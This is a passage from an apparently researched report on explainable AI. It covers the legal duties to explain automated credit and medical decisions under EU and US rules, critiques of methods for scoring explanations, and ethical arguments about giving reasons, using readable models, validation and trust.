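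Translation can introduce errors of its own. A lender may have to reduce hundreds of inputs to four phrases, and some of the sample phrases in Regulation B are as brief as "Length of employment". That phrase would be accurate if the model had counted an applicant's short employment against her, but she would not learn from it how long she needed to have been employed.

A separate rule, rather than the model, may have decided the case. Some lenders refuse anyone with a bankruptcy on file, whatever their score, and must then give that rule as a reason in the notice. Lenders told the researchers that they use complex procedures and their own judgement to combine such rules with the model's reasons. The notice could therefore be false even with a perfect attribution, if the lender explained the score when a rule had decided the case.

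None of these studies measured how often the letters lenders send are accurate, or which comparison groups lenders use. Wells Fargo's patent application does not show that the bank uses the procedure. To check the letters, an auditor would need a sample of them, along with the model, decision rules and code tables in use on the day of each refusal. The auditor could then determine whether the model or a rule made the decision, whether the named inputs affected the score, and whether the phrases in the letter describe those inputs.

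The auditor would also need to follow up with the recipients to learn how many found an error in their records and got the decision reversed. Accurate letters would not guarantee that recipients find and correct errors, since participants in the FCA's experiment often accepted wrongful refusals even when they could see which factors the algorithm had used.

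## What law and standards require of explanations

US lenders must accurately state their principal reasons for refusing credit. European law uses broader terms, such as "meaningful", "clear" and "comprehensible", and several of its rules are meant to help people challenge decisions. None of the rules or standards below sets a minimum score for faithfulness or trust, so an organisation that wants to demonstrate compliance has to decide what to measure.

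| Rule | Who owes what to whom | A measurement that could help show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An organisation that makes a fully automated decision owes the person meaningful information about the logic involved | Change her data as the explanation describes and rerun the model |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A lender owes a consumer a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment | Test the stated reasons against the model, then count how many applicants use them to find a planted error |
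| AI Act, Article 13 | A provider owes deployers the information they need to interpret the output | Check whether staff draw correct conclusions from sample outputs |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A provider owes deployers a system that people can effectively oversee | Count the wrong outputs that overseers reject |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer owes an affected person a clear and meaningful explanation of the decision and the AI system's role in it | Compare the explanation with records of how staff used the output |

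### What data protection law gives a refused applicant

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision only in recital 71, part of a preamble that guides interpretation but is not binding. The binding articles give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Article 15(1)(h)) and let them contest a decision and ask for a human to intervene (Article 22). *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right to contest a decision requires an explanation, because people can't effectively challenge a decision they don't understand.

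The EU Court of Justice has clarified these rights in two judgments. The first, in December 2023, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which had supplied a score to a lender that then refused a loan. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the Court ruled differently, the applicant might have learned nothing, since the agency could say it had not made the decision and the lender could say it did not know how the agency calculated the score.

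That judgment did not settle how much the applicant should be told. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria had required only aggregate weights, which show how much each factor counts across all cases. These can mislead an individual, since income might carry half the weight overall while a particular refusal depended on credit history. According to AlgoSoc, Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the Court in the SCHUFA case, thought the information should cover both the method of calculation and "the reasons for a certain result".

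The second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

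The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must be faithful, although the Court did not prescribe a test. An auditor could check a stated change by making it in the applicant's file and rerunning the model. But the Court did not specify which changes the lender must describe, so a lender could still cherry-pick its counterfactuals.

A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. An authority could therefore test an explanation against material the applicant never sees.

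### The new right for consumer borrowers

Since 20 November 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive has given consumers the right to an explanation when a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They can ask the lender to explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and request a review.

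Górski notes that this right is easier to invoke than the GDPR's, because automated processing only has to be "involved". A lender cannot avoid the right by having a loan officer make the final decision. It is less clear what the lender must explain. According to Górski, "logic" could mean anything from a statement that the lender used AI to the complete formula.

An auditor could test whether the stated reasons affected the score, but only a test with people can show whether the explanation is comprehensible. It would be better to check whether applicants challenge wrongful refusals and give the right reason than only to ask whether they found the explanation clear, because the explanations that satisfied people most in the FCA's experiment were not the ones that helped them most.

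### Whether Article 86 covers credit scoring

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, but sources disagree about whether it applies to people who are refused loans. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the consolidated text of July 2026, the right covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

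Annex III includes credit scoring, so Article 86(1) seems to cover a refused loan. Günther and colleagues use a loan refusal as their example of a decision the article can cover. The European consumer organisation BEUC includes credit among the decisions it says consumers need explained. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

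Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because paragraph 3 limits the article to cases where the right "is not otherwise provided for under Union law", and the Consumer Credit Directive already provides such a right.

Górski's reading is persuasive for ordinary consumer loans but probably too broad for credit scoring as a whole. Paragraph 3 removes the right only "to the extent" that another law provides it. The Consumer Credit Directive does not cover mortgages, most loans above €100,000 or money borrowed for a business. The GDPR may not provide the right either if a loan officer weighed the score against other evidence. A self-employed woman who was refused a business loan in this way might have a right to an explanation only under Article 86.

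It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates, which for Article 86 would be 2 August 2026. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could therefore argue that it has no duties under Article 86 until December 2027.

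The amended Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that bought a scoring model in early 2027 and never significantly changed its design might therefore remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Most patients have no right to an explanation under Article 86 because it covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. These include systems for triaging emergency patients, but not diagnostic software in general. Software that analyzes X-rays, for example, is classed as high-risk because it is a regulated medical product, not because Annex III lists it.

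Where Article 86 applies, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. A faithful list of SHAP values might not be enough, because a separate rule or a staff member may have decided the case. An auditor would also need records of how the deployer used the system's output.

### What providers must tell hospitals and banks

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear".

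The instructions must state the accuracy the provider tested and the metrics it used. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article does not require a measured error rate for that information. A hospital could therefore learn how often a pneumonia model is right without learning how often its heatmaps highlight areas that did not affect the diagnosis.

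The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, links explanation techniques directly to these requirements. A provider that included SHAP or heatmaps could describe them in the instructions. However, instructions that presented a misleading heatmap as an account of the model's reasoning would not be "correct". A careful provider would test the heatmaps and report the results, including the kinds of cases in which the heatmaps fail. Günther and colleagues suggest that their explanation cards could help meet Article 13 and give deployers material for the explanations they must give under Article 86.

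To test whether the instructions work, a provider could show hospital staff a set of outputs and ask what they can conclude from each. For example, if a heatmap highlights the lower left lung, a doctor should know whether the model would have given a lower score without that area. The provider can check her answer against the model, which it can't do with her rating of how helpful the instructions were.

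### Automation bias and human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can effectively oversee. Providers must enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it when necessary, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much.

A high trust score is poor evidence that this oversight works. Suppose two doctors each review 200 yes-or-no outputs from a pneumonia model, 20 of which are wrong.

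| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, out of 7 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 0 of 180 | 6 of 180 |
| Correct final decisions | 90% | 94% |

The first doctor trusts the model more but does not improve on its outputs. A hospital that used trust scores to demonstrate oversight would rate her above the colleague who catches most of the model's mistakes. Low trust would not prove good oversight either, since a doctor who distrusted every output might reject many correct ones.

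The rate at which staff override a model is also difficult to interpret. A rate of 2% could mean that the model is rarely wrong or that nobody is checking it. To tell the difference, a hospital has to use cases with known answers to measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on providers. Automation bias also depends on the system's design and its context of use, and the requirement to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce. For example, a provider can warn doctors about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans they must read in an hour.

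Awareness may not change behaviour. In Ventura and colleagues' skin-cancer experiment, people who learned about the model's weaknesses did not trust its predictions less. A questionnaire could show that hospital staff know what automation bias is without showing that they resist it.

### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a model that reads X-rays would still be a device, however good its explanations were.

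If software recommends a treatment from a patient's records, a useful explanation can help its developer avoid device regulation. FDA guidance recommends describing the software's logic, data and validation in plain language. That information could help a doctor decide whether the software suits her patients, but it might not help her notice a wrong recommendation for a particular patient.

A direct test would give doctors some wrong recommendations, with the stated basis for each, and count how many they reject. Seeing the reasons may not help doctors do better. Spitzer and colleagues found that it didn't when GPT-4's diagnosis and reasoning were both wrong.

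For software that remains a medical device, the FDA published transparency principles in 2024 with its Canadian and British counterparts. The principles encourage developers to communicate a model's performance, its limitations and, when available, its logic, but they do not set a minimum standard that explanations must meet.

### The state of technical standards

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Günther and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the standards were still in development. The European Union gave this delay as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Providers therefore do not yet have a harmonised test for showing that their explanations comply.

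The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Its explanations should be meaningful to the people they are for and accurately reflect why the system produced the output. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output.

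The second principle concerns whether people understand an explanation, and the third concerns whether it is faithful to the model. An organisation that adopted them would need to test explanations both with users and against the model. NIST let each organisation choose those tests and decide what results would be good enough.

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes what different groups want from explanations and which methods might provide it. It can help a bank shortlist methods, but choosing a recognised method does not show that the method's explanations of the bank's model are faithful.

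### An attempt to score methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) assess how well different explanation methods suit each legal duty. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability, brevity and whether an explanation names only inputs that affected the output. A legal expert on the team then judged which properties each article of the Act requires.

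For Article 86, the overall score is the average of three parts:

$$S=\frac{F+R+C}{3}$$

where $F$ is faithfulness, $R$ is robustness (mainly whether similar cases get similar explanations) and $C$ is brevity. The table shows the results for five of the methods, calculated from the published ratings. Anchors produces short if-then rules, RuleSHAP uses SHAP to build a longer set of rules, and DiCE produces counterfactuals.

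| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Averaging ratings is a poor way to model a legal requirement, because a high rating on one property can offset a low rating on a mandatory one. Sovrano and colleagues treat stability as mandatory under Article 86, yet Anchors ranks second despite the lowest possible stability rating, because its short rules raise its average. Short rules would not help a person who received different reasons each time she asked. Setting a minimum rating for each property would avoid this problem. The scale also makes weak methods look better than they are, since a method with the lowest rating on every property would still score 0.20.

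The ratings are uncertain. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature. The rankings stayed the same when the researchers varied the weights of the legal requirements by up to 0.2, but this does not show whether different ratings of the methods would change the rankings.

SHAP's perfect faithfulness score is particularly hard to reconcile with its near-random performance in most of Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. The score applies to exact SHAP values in general, but a bank needs to know whether the explanations from its own software support the claims in its letters.

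Sovrano and colleagues say their scores do not prove compliance. The scores also do not measure how an organisation presents an explanation, which largely determines whether a refused applicant finds it clear. Their framework is most useful for helping lawyers and engineers agree on which properties to test.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

State and colleagues showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and examples of similar applicants who received a different decision. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six follow-up interviews.

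The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' judgments depended largely on whether an explanation would help the applicant exercise her rights.

A faithful attribution could still fail that criterion. For example, an applicant who reads in a letter that income contributed 13 points to her risk may not know which income figure the bank used, whether it was correct, why income was relevant or how to ask for a review. European data protection authorities recommend giving some of this information, including the categories of data used, why they are relevant and how the organisation uses them in the decision.

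Nine experts are too few to show how lawyers in general would judge these methods, and courts might disagree with the experts. The study provides stronger evidence about what the explanations lacked. It cannot show whether the explanations were faithful to the model, because the experts judged the explanations as written and had no reason to test the model.

### Whether the law needs justification instead

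Górski thinks improving technical explanations will not solve the problem. Developers created them to find faults in models, but a consumer needs a justification she can understand and dispute. It should set out the facts of her case, the relevant laws and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to the decision. Without such a justification, Górski argues, the right to an explanation is a "regulatory fiction", because a lender can comply formally without helping anyone.

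The argument relies on a distinction between how someone reaches a decision and how they justify it. The parties to a case expect a judge to give legal reasons that can support the judgment, not to describe her neural activity or stray thoughts during the hearing. A Polish judge who consults an expert cannot justify a ruling merely by saying that the expert decided the matter. Górski argues that, likewise, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal merely by pointing to a credit score.

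In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, automated risk assessments contributed to discriminatory treatment of families, and officials relied on the results because the "computer said so". Even a perfectly faithful list of the factors behind a risk score would not have justified treating a family as suspect, because someone still had to ask whether those factors were good reasons for suspicion.

The FCA's experiment gives this argument some support. If stating the algorithm's rule distracted people from asking whether the rule made sense, requiring the letter to include a justification for the rule might have led them back to that question.

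The main objection is that a convincing justification can conceal why the bank refused the loan. Suppose the model rejected an applicant because of her postcode, but the bank's letter cited her low income and high debts. Those facts might be true and even lawful grounds for refusal. But if the bank lent to similar applicants from other areas, the letter would hide that the bank had treated her unfairly.

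The comparison with a judge is also imperfect. A judge must apply the law, and a higher court can overturn a ruling that the stated reasons do not support. A bank usually has more freedom to refuse a loan, so it can more easily find an acceptable reason afterwards. Discrimination law also depends on what influenced the decision, not only on whether the organisation could have defended it on other grounds. A letter that left out the factor that caused a refusal would be hard to reconcile with the Court's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied".

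Górski would still let staff use technical methods to examine the model before they write a justification for the applicant. Górski also suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to limit errors. Such a system would need the claim-by-claim checks described earlier.

A lender could combine the two approaches by first testing which factors affected the decision and then justifying its use of those factors. In the postcode example, it would have to tell the applicant that her postcode counted against her and explain why using it was lawful and relevant. A replacement test could show whether the postcode did count against her. A regulator or court would decide whether the lender's reason for using it was good enough.

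## Ethical arguments about requiring explanations

Whether the law should require explanations depends on what people lose without them. Some writers hold that institutions owe people reasons, no matter how much this reduces accuracy. Others would replace opaque models with ones simple enough to understand. Many writers on medicine put validation first, and a fourth group would keep post-hoc explanations but test them and state their limits.

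### Reasons as something institutions owe

Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient a low chance of survival and her doctors stop intensive treatment. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a key cause of disputes over such decisions is that hospitals are not open about whether they stopped treatment mainly because it would not work or because someone else needed the bed.

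Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, set out the moral case for giving reasons before they criticise it. Giving someone reasons treats her as a person who can judge them. They quote the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who writes that coercion without reasons "denies our moral agency and our political standing". Reasons show the losing side what to dispute in an appeal, and they matter even when no appeal is possible, because the losing side can still criticise the decision in public.

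Doctors' judgements can be opaque too, but *AI in Cardiac Imaging* points out that a patient can question a doctor about the parts that matter to her. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair procedure requires explainability in decisions about scarce treatment.

The loss of accuracy from requiring explanations is hard to ignore when errors can kill people. If an opaque triage model missed 20 of 1,000 emergencies and an explainable one missed 30, requiring the explainable model would leave ten more people untreated so that the others could receive explanations. The requirement is easier to defend for loan refusals, which the lender can reconsider.

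Wasserman Rozen and colleagues object on different grounds, arguing that the law values reasons mainly for their effect on the human decision-maker. A judge who must write reasons slows down and looks for a decision she can defend, but software that explains an output afterwards does not improve the output. They conclude that such explanations do little for the quality of decisions, due process or human dignity, but are very good at making decisions seem legitimate.

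This argument is persuasive about the moment of decision but less so about the design of the model. People choose a model's inputs, and a lender that would have to give "postcode" as a reason in its rejection letters has an incentive to remove it. The US Congress hoped adverse action notices would have a similar effect. But the incentive disappears if the lender can keep using postcode and give "low income" as the reason instead, so the argument from dignity depends on explanations being faithful.

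### Models that people can read

Rudin denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. When she helped predict electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting faults in the data, and the most accurate models were simple. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box and objects that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

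Readable models also make it easier to add what the model leaves out. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the defendant's current crime. Judges are supposed to take it into account themselves, but Rudin thinks many may not know that it is missing. Complicated models also invite clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is

$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73$$

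A defendant could check the two or three facts in a short model far more easily.

A rule that people can read can still be unfair. One version of Rudin's three-rule model predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even if he has no criminal record. A man judged by this rule can at least see that his sex counted against him and object.

Rudin suggests two laws. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She concedes that the ban could discourage companies from doing useful work if it applied too broadly, and that good interpretable models take expertise and computing time to build.

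Some methods for building readable models put an explicit price on complexity. The method behind the three-rule model looks for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of training cases misclassified}}{\text{number of training cases}}+\lambda\,\text{size}(f)$$

where size is the number of rules. With $\lambda=0.01$, an extra rule must reduce training error by at least one percentage point. A rule that corrected every mistake about a condition affecting 0.5% of patients could not meet that threshold, so the model would leave it out. Developers can lower $\lambda$, but the model then becomes longer. Overall accuracy might barely change either way, which is why a comparison of averages cannot settle whether simplicity is harmless.

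People may also misread a simple model. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the model's arithmetic were worse at correcting its largest mistake.

### Validation before explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, but they had good evidence that it did. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the term "Validation View" for the position that medical AI needs the same kind of evidence.

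In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) writes that a system, or the expert relying on it, can fully justify a recommendation only by showing how the recommendation follows from causal knowledge and the principles of the field. London argues that medicine itself often falls short of this standard. *Diffused responsibility* summarises the argument as being that doctors' decisions draw on a mixture of experience, association and causal evidence. London also warns, in a passage quoted in *Putting explainable AI in context*, that patients suffer when the demand for explanations takes priority over careful testing.

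Post-hoc explanations may even make matters worse. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports Babic and colleagues' argument that the opaque model still makes the decision, while the explanation gives users a false impression that they understand it, which they call "ersatz understanding". Other medical critics add that current methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients.

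A model can pass validation even if its predictions are right for the wrong reasons. Rudin describes a neural network that used the word "portable" on X-rays, which identified the type of scanner. If a hospital used portable scanners mainly for its sickest patients, this shortcut would improve the model's accuracy in a validation study on that hospital's scans. Testing at other hospitals or a faithful heatmap might expose the problem.

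Validation also does not tell the family in the futility case why treatment stopped, even if the model is right about 92% of patients and the hospital therefore has a reason to use it. An explanation of the model might not tell them either, because whether the doctors needed the bed is a fact about the hospital. *Putting explainable AI in context* proposes "institutional explanations" for medical AI, which cover how the institution uses the system as well as how the model works.

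Blackman reviewed arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction is sensible because a doctor who examines the patient and makes the decision can give her own reasons, even if she cannot explain the model.

### Keeping explanations that have known limits

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate the model's reasoning. It argues that they can still improve users' working understanding, increase the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The experiments with clinicians only weakly support the claim about accuracy, because most of the improvement came from the model's predictions rather than its explanations. The case is stronger where developers have tested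 the explanations and say what readers may conclude from them, as explanation cards are meant to do.

However, readers may ignore such labels. Ventura and colleagues checked whether participants had noticed their warning about the skin-cancer model. The warned group averaged 3.99 out of 5 on this check, compared with 3.40 for everyone else, but they did not trust the predictions less. Apparently they noticed the warning but did not apply it to the cases they saw.

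Experience may not correct this either. Ventura and colleagues found that the set of 15 predictions people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the model's performance. They suggest that people noticed how good the predictions were. But most of their comparisons used the model's performance on those same 15 predictions, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given identical trust ratings. The set accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings.

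If testing showed that heatmaps were unreliable for patients with pacemakers, a hospital could have its software withhold them for those patients rather than only print a warning. Doctors would then not have to remember the exception.

### The proposal to stop explaining models to users

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would give up post-hoc explanations as a way to earn users' trust. They would keep the same tools for developers to find faults in models, and they do not object to models that people can read. The 49 authors include Stefan Haufe, who has criticised attributions to suppressor variables, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, a critic of explanations for individual patients.

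They call it a false assumption that explanations can calibrate trust, or match it to how well a system performs. They cite research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and a study in which people trusted genuine explanations about as much as placebos with no useful information. They also cite Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate even when it provided heatmaps. Accuracy fell at least as far without heatmaps, so the experiment shows that the heatmaps didn't solve the problem, but not that they caused it.

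Afroogh and colleagues also argue on logical grounds that if an explanatory model fully matches the original, the original was never a black box and needs no separate explanation. If the match is incomplete, they argue, someone needs a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on. This argument is less convincing than their evidence, because a counterfactual explanation, such as that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan, can be true without reproducing the rest of the model. An auditor can check it by running the original model, without a third.

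They want experts to test outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify systems that perform well, rather than rely on explanations. The public would rely on those experts as patients rely on doctors and pharmacists. They argue that asking experts to approve explanations would create "expert-endorsed misinformation" whenever the explanations were unfaithful. They acknowledge that experts can be biased, that certification could cause delays, and that powerful interests could capture it.

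Afroogh and colleagues' claim about trust is too broad if it means that explanations never help. In the maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a hard answer easy to check. Afroogh and colleagues also recommend making users stop and ask why a recommendation might be wrong, and a checkable explanation could help users answer that question. Certification has the same limitation as validation, because an applicant refused by a certified credit model would still not know which entry in her file to correct.

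### Why more trust is the wrong aim

All these proposals are partly about trust, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that people should place trust with good judgement, not blindly. She later said that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life" (O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*). People do better to trust the trustworthy and no one else. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much.

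O'Neill suggests judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the relevant matter. She might trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. For a credit model, this means judging whether the model performs competently and reliably and whether the lender describes it honestly.

A simple measure of well-placed trust compares how often people accept right and wrong advice:

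$$W=\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{right})-\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})$$

$W$ is zero for someone who accepts all advice and for someone who rejects all of it. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 80% to 90% and of wrong advice from 40% to 60%. People trust the model more, but $W$ falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

O'Neill does not think transparency is enough to fix this. Too much information can confuse people. They need information they can check and trace to its source. It also helps if the party they are asked to trust has something to lose. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys socks because it takes them back without asking questions. A lender could similarly promise to approve any applicant who makes the change it recommends in its rejection letter.

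### How a persuasive explanation can wrong its reader

Suppose a lender tests two refusal letters on 10,000 people each, and 500 refusals in each group are mistaken. People who receive the plain letter rate their trust at 4.1 out of 7, and 150 of those wrongly refused challenge the decision. People who receive a warmer, more fluent letter rate their trust at 5.2, and only 60 of those wrongly refused challenge the decision. A lender that wanted higher trust would choose the second letter, and 90 more people would leave a mistaken refusal unchallenged.

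Those people lose the chance to object as well as the loan, because the letter made them feel they had no grounds to. O'Neill writes that deceivers exempt themselves from obligations they rely on others to meet, and a lender expects applicants to tell the truth about their income. She distinguishes deception from honest error, so a lender that sincerely believed a faulty attribution would not be a deceiver. A lender that chose its wording to reduce complaints and never checked whether the reasons were true would have a much weaker excuse.

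A fluent but unfaithful explanation would be just as convincing when the model was wrong as when it was right. On O'Neill's account, informed consent matters because it shows that nobody deceived or coerced the patient. A patient's agreement would not show that if the reason she was given was false, even if one might defend persuading her because she was frightened and needed the treatment.

### What each position would have an auditor measure

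| Position | What to measure | A result that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions owe people reasons | Whether recipients can name the true reason and use it to find a planted error | Applicants like the letter but cannot say what to dispute |
| Use readable models | The accuracy of the best readable model, overall and for small groups | A readable model does as well as the opaque one in use |
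| Validate first | Errors and patients' outcomes, including at other hospitals | Accuracy falls where the scanners are different |
| Keep tested explanations | Faithfulness in each type of case, and whether users act on the stated limits | Doctors follow heatmaps in cases the label warns about |

A regulator that banned black-box models wherever an "equally accurate" readable model exists would have to decide how large a difference in accuracy still counts as equal, because an accuracy of 80% measured on 1,000 test cases has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

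An X-ray model that gets excellent results at twenty hospitals without explaining its outputs would satisfy those who put validation first, but not those who think patients deserve reasons. A doctor can partly make up for the missing explanation by examining the patient and justifying her own diagnosis. When a lender refuses applicants automatically, nobody has made a judgement they could justify, so the case for requiring a faithful explanation is stronger.
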